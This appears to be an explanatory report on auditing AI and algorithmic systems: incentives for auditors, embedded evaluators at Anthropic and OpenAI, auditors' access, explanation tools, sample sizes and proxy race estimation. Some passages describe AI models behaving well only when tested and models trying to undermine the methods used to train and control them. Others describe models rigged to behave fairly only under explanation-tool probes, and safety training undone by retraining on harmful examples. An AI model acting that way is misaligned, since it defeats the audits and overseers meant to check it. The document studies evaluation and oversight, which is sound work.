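Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial with 473 of these plants. About half, chosen at random, continued to hire and pay their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to some of the plants to repeat the measurements. In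 the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors routinely filed false reports, which tended to put emissions just under the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but Duflo and colleagues found that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. Plants responded by cutting their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a modest drop compared with the usual spread between plants.

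This is strong evidence that the usual arrangement can corrupt an audit and that better incentives can largely repair it. It is weaker evidence about payment alone, because the researchers changed the payment, the assignment and the checking together, and nobody can say how much each contributed. An auditor paid from a central fund might still cut corners if they never expect a second measurement.

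Some of this should carry over to AI quite well. A hiring audit, like a pollution audit, often comes down to comparing one number with a limit. A second auditor could recompute a sample of impact ratios from the employer's records with little extra effort. Regulators could also look for a pattern like the one in Gujarat. If commissioned auditors kept reporting impact ratios just above 0.8 and almost never just below it, that would be a reason to check their work.

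Other features of the trial are harder to reproduce. Random assignment requires a pool of auditors who can all do the job, and more people can measure smoke than can assess a frontier AI model. A regulator that wants accurate reports also helps. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, Gujarat's regulator took part from the start, approved the changes and had members on the study team. In the United States, by contrast, Raji and colleagues found that agencies lacked the capacity to audit algorithms themselves. They note that a bill proposed in 2022 would have created 75 positions at the Federal Trade Commission to help fill the gap.

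Many AI audits end in a judgement that a second measurement cannot settle. Two honest evaluators may well disagree about whether a model could deceive its developers, whereas engineers measuring emissions from the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings.

### Building a profession

Unlike financial auditors, AI auditors mostly work without rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and misconduct. American states have begun to legislate. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on the subject, SB 813 and AB 1405. The state has until January 2029 to set up a registry of AI auditors.

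AB 1405 began as a proposal to make auditors enrol with a state agency and to let the public report misconduct. SB 813 began as a plan for the state's attorney general to designate private organisations that would certify AI models, with some legal protection for developers who obtained a certificate. The Gujarat results are a reason to be wary of any such scheme. If developers can choose and pay their certifier, certifiers have an incentive to be lenient, even if the state has approved them.

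A registry would help a buyer find an auditor and check for past complaints, but it would not by itself change who selects or pays the auditor. Raji and colleagues, who compared audit systems in fields from finance to nursing homes, treat professional standards as only one part of a working system. They list other parts that have to be designed separately: the choice of targets, the auditor's independence, legal protection and access, and what happens after the audit.

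Illinois went further in 2026 and required AI developers to undergo audits. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that an evaluator of frontier models needs both expertise and independence. The evaluator has to understand, for example, how a model might behave well only because it is being trained or tested, and should not hold shares in the developer. Few organisations meet both requirements. Large consultancies have the staff but little experience testing frontier models. The small research groups that specialise in such tests have few staff, many of whom know the developers well. A legal duty creates demand for auditors faster than anyone can train them, and if there are too few, companies may buy inadequate audits.

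### Evaluators inside Anthropic

One of the small research groups is METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI agents and studies whether their developers could lose control of them. It is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept gifts from employees of frontier developers, but the companies give it large amounts of free use of their models. METR used to be wary of the word "auditor", and wrote in a clarification that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight.

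In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic also works with the consultancy Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, but both have less access and narrower rights to publish than METR.

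This arrangement does not quite fit the usual categories. The company does not pay the evaluators, but they depend on an agreement with it, so their work is not strictly an independent audit.

A report that METR published three weeks later shows how much a right to redact can matter. Part of the work predated the October announcement, and the terms of the work let Anthropic remove any non-public information. METR spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes that conclusion, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

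METR had kept the right to say that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see how much they are taking on trust. But nobody outside the two organisations can repeat the analysis the way the engineers in Gujarat repeated the smoke measurements.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives other details of the process from METR's report. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. One member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its access to companies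 in future.

### Auditor capture

An auditor is captured when it starts to serve the interests of the company it is supposed to check. This need not involve money. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to check it, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic could withdraw any powers it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts people from AI laboratories. Gyges points out that accountants with ties this close to a client would probably have to step aside.

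Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison with good reason, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors when it dislikes their report.

METR's published work counts against the idea that it has already been captured. In May 2026 METR said publicly that Anthropic had not adequately supported a conclusion in its February risk report, and it later updated its review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

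METR also found a difference between what Anthropic published and what it wrote privately, which no outsider could have noticed without seeing both versions. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

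METR has shown that it will criticise its host, at least on questions of evidence and wording. Refusing payment removes one of the pressures that distorted the audits in Gujarat, but Anthropic still chose METR and could choose someone else. An evaluator that depends on access for its work may protect that access much as a paid auditor protects a contract.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works on an agreed topic and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. The terms also cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and dispute resolution.

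On paper, the assessors have considerable access. TMTPost's *OpenAI引入四家独立机构开展AI安全评估* reports that they may consult internal models, source code and training data. But the projects are short and narrow. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short, but considered the four groups credible and their projects valuable. He also noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily.

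Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out the most ambitious of these plans. Six Apollo staff would spend four months at OpenAI, studying training, testing and everyday use of the models inside the company for signs that models try to undermine the methods used to train and control them. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that, by Apollo's account, OpenAI had narrowed the project by early December, perhaps so far that the team would be unable to reach a definite finding. Apollo had insisted from the start on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, because readers might otherwise have mistaken an inconclusive report for a reassuring one.

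## Getting access to the system

Like Apollo's team at OpenAI, auditors of lending and hiring systems can find out only as much as the company's limits on access allow.

An auditor might want to know whether a credit card lender treats minority applicants fairly. The lender uses a model to estimate each applicant's chance of repaying, and approves everyone with an estimate of 85% or more.

### Levels of access

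| What the auditor sees | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public outputs | Do visitors from different neighbourhoods see different card offers? | What share of each group does the lender approve? |
| Answers to queries (black-box access) | Would the same applicant get a different decision at another address? | How many real applicants does this affect? |
| Past decisions and repayment records | Did approved applicants in each group repay at the same rate? | Would the rejected applicants have repaid? |
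| Scores as well as decisions | Would a cut-off of 80% shrink the approval gap? | Why did an applicant score badly? |
| The model itself (white-box access) | How does the model use addresses? | Why did the lender choose a model that uses them? |
| Training data, documents and staff (outside-the-box access) | Did the lender know about a gap and consider alternatives? | How will the finished model treat a particular applicant? |

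Auditors don't need permission to collect public outputs. They can open test accounts and record which cards the lender's website offers, or ask real applicants to donate copies of their decision letters. Neither method gives a reliable approval rate. The lender checks credit histories, so an invented person will rarely get as far as a decision, and applicants who feel wronged may be more willing than others to donate their letters.

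With black-box access, the auditor can submit any application and see the decision. As in a correspondence test, it can submit two applications that differ only in address. But the approval rate among invented applications depends on which ones the auditor invents, so the auditor also needs to know who applies to estimate the real rates.

Records of past decisions provide that information, and repayment records show whether the approved applicants repaid. Nobody can observe whether the rejected applicants would have. If the records include scores, the auditor can at least see how far the rejected applicants were from the cut-off. Scores can also reduce the number of cases the auditor has to examine.

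An auditor with access to the model can trace how it arrives at a score, but needs documents and staff to learn why it was built that way. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives an example from Facebook. Around 2017, a formula behind its news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. Facebook's data scientists found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the formula in 2017 could have asked Facebook to justify the weight.

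Outside researchers mostly depend on what companies volunteer, although EU law gives some of them a right to data from large platforms. According to *Addressing the regulatory gap*, companies sometimes provide only documents. Access to documents does not include the other levels of access, and an auditor with only documents cannot run any tests.

### The case against relying on queries

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that an auditor who can only submit queries will miss serious problems. Queries can reveal failures, but the auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and cannot rule out failures on the rest. The results also depend on which tests the auditor thinks of, and a company that knows the test inputs can correct its answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. The auditor also cannot see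 which part of a system produced an answer. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the model may be safe, or a separate filter may have blocked the request.

White-box access lets an auditor search for failures more systematically. The auditor can calculate how a small change to each part of an input would affect the output, and use the result to construct inputs that make the system fail. For image-recognition systems, this works much better than unguided guessing. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on closed language models, including GPT-4, using open models, whose inner workings they could see.

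An auditor can also examine what information a model holds internally. Casper and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect conversations and look for flattery, but one with white-box access can test whether a user's politics can be detected from the model's internal state. If they can't, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot will not tailor its answers in this way. Finally, the auditor can retrain the model to see whether abilities that the developer tried to remove come back. Researchers have almost entirely undone the safety training of some language models by retraining them on a small number of harmful examples.

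These arguments are strongest for large AI models. The credit-card lender's model takes a fixed list of facts about each applicant, and an auditor measuring average approval rates has little need to search for rare inputs that break it. Three of the paper's authors also worked at Apollo Research, which has an interest in wider access for evaluators. When the paper appeared in January 2024, the known outside audits of leading AI models had relied on queries and a few documents. The evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI see much more.

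The paper recommends that auditors of any system state in their reports what access they had, because a passing result based on a few queries can give the public false confidence and discourage closer checks.

### How access limits the evidence

Cen and Alur reach a milder conclusion. They consider black-box access the minimum for a meaningful audit and would add further access only where the audit's question requires it.

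Their main reason is that the same data and training methods can produce different models. If the lender handed over its training data but not its model, two teams could use the data to train equally accurate models that approve different people, and the auditor would not know which one resembled the lender's. Knowing the training procedure or the model's general structure does not remove this doubt. The auditor has to test the finished model to get evidence about the system that makes the decisions. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the model's parameters to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component.

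Queries also let an auditor run the same test on every lender's model, and repeat it after a redesign, without seeing any trade secrets. Hiring managers who know that an auditor is watching can hide their prejudices, whereas software gives the auditor the same answers it would give anyone else. This holds only if the company connects the auditor to the model it actually uses, and Cen and Alur list verifying this among the unsolved problems. However, queries reveal nothing about what the company intended, which often matters in US law.

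How much evidence an auditor needs depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the law allows an approval gap of at most 5 percentage points, and a lender releases only 50 decisions from each group. It approved 35 of the majority applicants and 30 of the minority applicants, a gap of 10 points. With so few decisions, the true gap could plausibly be anything from 9 points in the minority's favour to 29 points against it. This is too wide a range to prove either compliance or a violation, so the lender passes if the auditor has to prove a violation and fails if the lender has to prove compliance. With 5,000 decisions from each group and the same approval rates, the true gap would almost certainly be between 8 and 12 points, and the lender would fail whoever had the burden of proof.

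A lender with a large gap gains from releasing few records if the law presumes that it complies. If lenders must instead prove that they comply, one with a small gap has a reason to release as many records as the auditor wants. Lawmakers can therefore get access that companies would otherwise refuse by putting the burden of proof on them. But this would be hard on a small lender that treats everyone fairly and has too few applicants to prove it.

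### Companies' objections and the replies

Companies that refuse access usually cite trade secrets, privacy, security or the risk that people will game the system. When Google lobbied on the EU's AI law in 2021, it argued that there are always better ways to verify a system's performance than access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, examine the arguments about gaming and trade secrets and find them weaker than companies suggest. Disclosure leads to harmful gaming only under four conditions:

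- The system relies on an imperfect stand-in for what the decision-maker really wants to know.
- People can change the characteristic that the system measures.
- The change costs them little.
- The change improves their result without making them any more deserving of it.

The risk that applicants will game a credit model is a poor reason to refuse an audit, because the lender could show the model's rules to an auditor without revealing them to applicants. If applicants learned that the model gives higher scores to people who list a landline, for example, they could game it by adding a number to the form. Not every rule can be gamed this way, since an applicant who starts paying on time after learning that late payments lower the score has become a better borrower.

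Trade secrecy is supposed to let inventors recover their investment before competitors copy them. It normally has limits, because a competitor may work out the secret independently or buy the product and take it apart. Cofone and Strandburg point out that these limits hardly constrain secrecy about decision systems. A rival cannot buy a lender's model or get access to the lender's repayment records, so the secret may last much longer than is needed to recover the investment. The case for secrecy is even weaker when a public body has paid for the system or built its own. Even so, officials in New York City have cited both trade secrecy and the risk of gaming to withhold details of the lottery that assigns children to schools.

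Cofone and Strandburg propose that companies disclose information in stages. Every company would publish its error rates and its decisions by group, which would tell competitors little about how the model works. If the figures showed large disparities, the company would have to justify them or disclose more, and some details could go only to regulators or auditors. Many companies cannot fully calculate the error rates this proposal depends on. A lender, for example, does not know whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans. Cofone and Strandburg reply that approval rates are still available, and that a company that cannot estimate its errors should have to explain why it relies on the system.

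The law does not always help auditors gain access. The risk assessment section of California's privacy statute does not require businesses to divulge trade secrets. European regulators who handle personal data must show that their access is necessary and proportionate.

Casper and colleagues describe several ways to protect a model and its data during an audit. The company can keep the model on its own servers and let auditors test it through an interface that prevents copying. It can also give auditors a mock model and invented data for developing their tests, then run the finished tests on the real model and data. This also protects applicants' privacy, because the auditors never handle the real records. For unrestricted access, auditors can work in a secure room at the company, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Financial auditors already see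 sensitive information under confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest.

These methods reduce the risk of a leak but do not remove it. Some combinations of internal measurements would let an auditor reconstruct a model without copying it, so the company needs a way to challenge particular requests, and a third party has to settle the dispute. But companies already accept a similar risk with their own employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit.

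### A regulator who sees only a summary

Even with full access, a regulator may be unable to understand a model with hundreds of variables. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) analyses what the regulator should do in that case. In the paper's mathematical model, the lender wants accurate predictions, while the regulator also wants a smaller gap between groups. The regulator sees only a short summary of the lender's model, showing how the scores vary with a few chosen variables.

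The regulator can force the lender to use a model simple enough to understand completely. Alternatively, it can allow a complex model and dictate what the summary must look like. The lender's score then has two parts:

score = weighted sum of the summary variables + the rest of the lender's preferred model

The regulator decides how heavily each factor in the summary counts, but the lender can use any other factor as it likes. If the summary covers past defaults but not credit limits, for example, a gap may remain between groups whose credit limits differ.

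Blattner and colleagues prove that the regulator should prefer the complex model when its disagreement with the lender is easier to summarise than the whole task of predicting repayment. If L is the score the lender would choose and R is the score the regulator would choose, the condition is that a weighted sum of a few variables comes closer to L − R than to R, measured by average squared error.

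The regulator should therefore choose summary variables that capture the disagreement. A general summary uses the variables that best predict repayment, but a regulator worried about a racial gap should ask about those that best predict an applicant's race.

The researchers tested this on the credit files of about 300,000 Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012. They built models from 518 variables using 80% of the files, then tested the models on the remaining files. Each summary contained five variables. The general one included the share of a borrower's accounts that had ever been overdue, while the targeted one included the borrower's average credit limit. The test used the 85% cut-off from the example above.

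| Rule for the lender | Approval gap between majority and minority applicants | Prediction error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 4.5 points | 0.093 |
| Complex model, general summary | 0.9 points | 0.103 |
| Complex model, targeted summary | Close to 0 | 0.103 |
| Simple model, lender's choice | 1.8 points | 0.110 |
| Simple model, regulator's choice | 1.0 point | 0.114 |

According to the paper's introduction, a very simple model reduces the gap by only 1.0 point. The detailed results show that 1.0 point is the gap that remains under the regulator's preferred simple model, so that model reduced the gap by much more than the introduction claims. It still left a larger gap than either summary did, and it made the predictions worse.

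The near-zero gap applies only to approvals at the 85% cut-off. Under the targeted summary, majority applicants' average score was still 4 points higher than minority applicants', compared with 10 points without oversight, so a lender with a different cut-off might still have an approval gap. The simple models used only five variables. A linear model with all 518 variables had an error of 0.096, almost as low as the best complex model, which suggests that most of the lost accuracy came from leaving out variables. A regulator might do well with a readable model of 20 or 30 variables.

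Choosing the right summary mattered less in a second test, in which the regulator was worried about losses in a recession. Both summaries improved the lender's predictions for bad times by about the same amount, because both included variables about past credit trouble.

The theory generously assumes that the regulator knows as much about the applicants as the lender does, and knows exactly where the lender's aims differ from its own. It also assumes that the summary is accurate and that the lender obeys the rule. The tests further assumed that the lender cares only about accuracy. A lender that wanted to keep minority applicants out could comply on the five summary variables and discriminate through the other 513. The racial data were also estimates, which the researchers inferred from each person's name and address.

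### Explanation tools as evidence

Companies often use general-purpose tools to explain a complex model's decisions. One of the best known, LIME, makes small changes to an application, records how the model responds, and fits a simple formula to the results. Another, SHAP, estimates how much each variable contributed to the score. For a rejected applicant, either tool might show that a short credit history counted most. Such explanations are weak evidence of how the model decides, because they come from a separate approximation of it.

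*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) warns that a slight change to an application can produce a very different explanation even when the model's prediction stays the same. These explanations also reflect correlations the model has learned, which may not match the real causes. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Gideon and John, 2026) concludes that a system can pass every fairness test based on such explanations and still be profoundly unfair. Explanations may also be less informative for minority applicants, according to research cited in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026).

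A dishonest company can exploit these tools, which work by sending the model artificial variations of an application. Researchers have built models that detect these variations and behave fairly only when processing them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that an explanation offered as evidence of fairness then proves only that someone generated one. Asking a language model to explain itself is no safer, since Casper and colleagues report that its stated reasons tend not to match how it reached the answer.

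Models that people can read directly avoid this problem. One such model, which predicted deaths from pneumonia, learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk, because doctors had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. Anyone reading the model could see the mistake, but a black box would have applied the same rule to new patients without anyone noticing.

An auditor of a complex model can get better evidence by changing the suspicious information and checking whether the decision changes. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) does this for software that screens job applicants. It separates variables that may stand in for a protected trait, such as race, from genuine qualifications, and alters only the stand-ins. In its evaluation, the size of the weights reported by an explanation method did not identify the decisions that bias had changed. Someone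 still has to decide which variables count as stand-ins, and an applicant's address could plausibly go on either list. But the test requires only black-box access, so an auditor can run it without relying on the company's explanation.

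## Drawing the sample and computing the result

Changing one applicant's address shows how a system treats that applicant, but to learn how it treats a group, an auditor has to examine many cases and account for sampling error.

### The margin of error around an impact ratio

In the earlier example, software advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.8. A different sample of 100 men and 100 women would have given a somewhat different ratio. A 95% confidence interval expresses this sampling uncertainty. If auditors computed one for each of many samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio.

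Statisticians usually work out the interval for a ratio on a logarithmic scale:

standard error = √((1 − 0.5) / 50 + (1 − 0.4) / 40) = 0.158

Each term is a group's rejection rate divided by the number of its members who advanced. Multiplying 0.158 by 1.96 gives 0.31, so the interval runs from 0.8 × e^(−0.31) to 0.8 × e^(0.31), or from 0.59 to 1.09. This range includes both women advancing at less than three-fifths of the men's rate and the software slightly favouring women, so a sample of 100 people per group is too small for an auditor to tell a fair tool from a badly skewed one.

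The reliability of an interval can depend on how it is calculated. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) compared two standard methods in simulated audits with 1,250 cases per reporting period. For comparisons of true positive rates, 92% of the intervals from one method contained the true value, compared with 85% from the other.

When an interval contains the pass mark, small technical choices could change the verdict. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, varied how computers ran the calculations while keeping the models, records and thresholds the same. A language model that had selected 45% of people selected 54% when it ran in a compressed number format. The gap between men and women fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points, which turned a fail into a pass under a 5-point limit. Such reversals were uncommon. For a smaller language model and two kinds of simpler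 model, compressed formats changed 6 of the 17 verdicts whose interval contained the pass mark and none of the other 43.

### How many cases an audit needs

An audit's statistical power is its chance of detecting a gap that really exists. Auditors often aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of cases this takes. With equal groups whose selection rates are a and b, it becomes:

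cases per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)) / (true gap − tolerated gap)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If the true rates are 50% and 40% and the auditor tolerates no gap, the audit needs 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.10², or about 385 people per group. If the rates are 50% and 45%, it needs about 1,560 per group. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

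A tolerance has a similar effect. If the law allows a gap of 5 points and the true gap is 10, the auditor needs about 1,540 people per group to show a violation. If the true gap is exactly 5 points, no sample is large enough. Likewise, if a tool's true impact ratio is exactly 0.8, no sample is large enough to prove that it is lower.

An audit also needs a larger sample when the groups differ in size. If one group makes up a tenth of the applicants, a random sample has to include about 2,100 people to detect the 10-point gap, compared with 770 when the groups are equal. An auditor who can choose whom to examine should therefore sample the smaller group at a higher rate.

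Some measures use only part of the sample, so they can require a larger one. Singh and colleagues tested a model that predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. Detecting its 9-point gap in selection rates between Black and white people would take 855 cases. Detecting the larger, 11-point gap in true positive rates would take 1,379, because only people who actually earned more than $50,000 count towards those rates.

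A small sample favours the company when the auditor has to prove a violation, as in the earlier lending example. For internal audits that aim to show a model is fair, Singh and colleagues suggest reversing the test, so that the auditor assumes the gap is unacceptable until the data rule that out. Reversing the test would also make sense for any audit that ends in a certificate.

### Past decisions, matched pairs and invented applicants

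A large sample does not help if the cases cannot answer the auditor's question.

| Design | What the auditor learns | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Past decisions | How often real applicants in each group advanced | The groups may differ in their qualifications |
| Matched pairs | Whether changing a name or other signal changes the result | Bias may work through something the auditor left unchanged |
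| Invented applicants | How the system handles cases missing from the records | The invented cases may not resemble real ones |

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used the first two designs on the same material in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. They obtained 801 applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a résumé and interview answers, and asked the language model GPT-3.5 to rate every applicant from 1 to 5.

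The researchers first compared selection rates, and the result depended on the cut-off. If only a rating of 5 counted as selection, Black and Hispanic applicants were selected more often than white applicants. With a cut-off of 4, white applicants were selected more often, and with a cut-off of 3 the rates were nearly equal. Even with 801 applicants, the estimates at the higher cut-offs were imprecise. The researchers also could not tell whether a difference came from the model or from the applicants' qualifications.

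They then made eight versions of each application, whose names, pronouns and titles suggested different combinations of race and sex, and gave them to eight models. The models generally rated women moderately above men, and Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants moderately above white ones. Companies have since replaced these early-2024 models, so the scores are weak evidence about current products, but the comparison of methods still holds.

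Matched pairs also need fewer cases. Suppose software advances 50 of 100 applications under men's names and 40 of the same 100 under women's names, and the only ten results that change are applications rejected under the woman's name. If changes were equally likely in either direction, all ten would go the same way in only about one in 500 such audits. The same gap between 100 unrelated men and 100 unrelated women could plausibly be due to chance.

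The weakness of this method is that it tests only the signals the auditor changes. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues, and found that they could still predict race and sex quite accurately from the remaining text. Software that ignored names but penalised those subtler clues would pass a name-swapping test. The researchers also replaced everyone's college with one of three Texas universities, because a historically Black or women's college would have contradicted some of the invented identities. This change also hid any bias that worked through the choice of college.

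Wholly invented applicants are useful when a product is new or the company refuses to share records. They count as "test data" under New York City's rules on hiring audits, which define the term as data that is not historical, according to ETO AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*. As with invented credit applications, the result depends on which applicants the auditor invents. If most are strong, the software may advance nearly everyone, and the audit may miss a gap that borderline applicants would have revealed.

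### Auditing one decision at a time

An auditor can combine the first two designs if they have past decisions and can query the system. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* applies the test described earlier to every past application, setting the variables that reveal sex, race and age to the values of the most favoured group. If a decision changes, the auditor flags it for a person to review.

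The study tried this on Adult, a public set of US census records used in place of job applications. Of 14,653 decisions, 8% changed. In 0.9%, the model had rejected someone it would otherwise have advanced. One such person's record scored 28 out of 100 as submitted and 66 after it was altered. The tool's itemised explanation accounted for only about 21 points of the 38-point difference, because it came from a simpler approximation of the model.

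Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest changes in score found 55% of the wrongly rejected people, compared with 6% for a review that prioritised members of disadvantaged groups. But this comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the study defined "wrongly rejected" using the same test. The researcher had also trained the audited model, so a commercial product might give quite different results.

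Reversing every flagged decision raised women's impact ratio from 0.08 to 0.45, still far below 0.8. Education and working hours, which the study treated as legitimate qualifications, also differed between men and women. A per-decision audit can show reviewers which people's cases to check, but the auditor still has to compare the groups.

### When nobody recorded race or sex

These comparisons require the auditor to know who belongs to which group, but often nobody has asked. US lenders, for example, generally may not collect an applicant's race except for mortgages. Gaebler and colleagues also had no self-reported data, so they coded their applicants' race and sex by watching the interview videos.

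When auditors have thousands of records, they usually estimate race from surnames and addresses. The best-known method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which US regulators have used in lending cases. For each racial group, it multiplies the share of people with the person's surname who belong to the group by the share of the group's population that lives in the person's neighbourhood. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

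For example, a person might have a surname whose bearers are 60% white and 40% Black, and live in a neighbourhood that is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's white residents and 4 in 10,000 of its Black residents. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives a white-to-Black ratio of 0.6 × 1 to 0.4 × 4, or 0.6 to 1.6, so the person has a 73% chance of being Black. Many auditors then simply label the person Black.

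*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) checked a version that also uses first names against the self-reported race of 1.85 million voters in North Carolina. That version labelled 81% of them correctly, but it labelled about a third of Black voters as white, and about a fifth of the people it labelled Black were white.

Such errors can make a system that barely passes appear to pass easily. Suppose a system selects 50% of white people and 40% of Black people, and the labels confuse these two groups at the North Carolina error rates. If the errors are unrelated to the system's decisions, the system will appear to select 48.9% of white people and 42.3% of Black people. The measured impact ratio is then 0.86, although the true ratio is 0.8.

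The errors often depend on things that affect the decision, which can widen the measured gap. Xin and colleagues compared car insurance premiums across 100 North Carolina postcodes. With self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. Mislabelling alone should have shrunk the gap to $1.71, but the measured gap rose to $3.42. The method relies on addresses, so its errors vary by neighbourhood, as premiums do. This is probably a harsh test, because the study gave everyone of the same age and sex in a postcode the same premium. A decision that depended less on location might show less distortion.

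More accurate race labels do not reliably make the measured gap more accurate. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) cites research that found only a weak relationship between the two. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that an auditor generally cannot determine the true gap from estimated race alone, but may be able to put bounds on it. Asking even some applicants for their race would at least let the auditor check how often the labels are wrong and in which direction.

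### Stopping when the evidence suffices

The sample-size formula fixes the number of cases in advance, which wastes queries when a system is obviously fair or unfair. In a sequential test, the auditor checks the evidence after each case and stops once it is strong enough.

Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, tested this with a tolerance of 5 points. After each query, their method takes the most plausible gap above the tolerance and the most plausible gap within it, and compares how well each fits the results. The auditor declares a violation if the gap above the tolerance fits 16 times better, and compliance if the gap within it fits 4.75 times better. If neither happens within 4,000 queries, the audit is inconclusive.

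They also varied whether the auditor could see only the decision, the model's score between 0 and 1, or the logit, which is the raw number from which the model computes that score. The table gives the average number of queries for one of their models on two sets of census records, ACS and Adult, with men and women as the groups.

| Data and measure | True gap | Decisions | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
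| ACS, selection rates | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| Adult, selection rates | 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| ACS, true positive rates | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 1,060 | Usually inconclusive |
| Adult, true positive rates | 7.5 points | Usually inconclusive | Usually inconclusive | Usually inconclusive |

Access to the model's scores or logits, as well as its decisions, helped most with selection rates. Scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both produce an approval, but they carry different information. With logits, the ACS audit of selection rates needed about a third as much data, but the audit of true positive rates got worse. Neither scores nor logits helped when the gap on the Adult dataset was close to the tolerance.

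An auditor who uses scores tests the gap between the groups' average scores, which can differ from the gap in decisions. Pitsiorlas and colleagues had to set a separate tolerance for scores and another for logits, so part of the savings may reflect where they set those tolerances.

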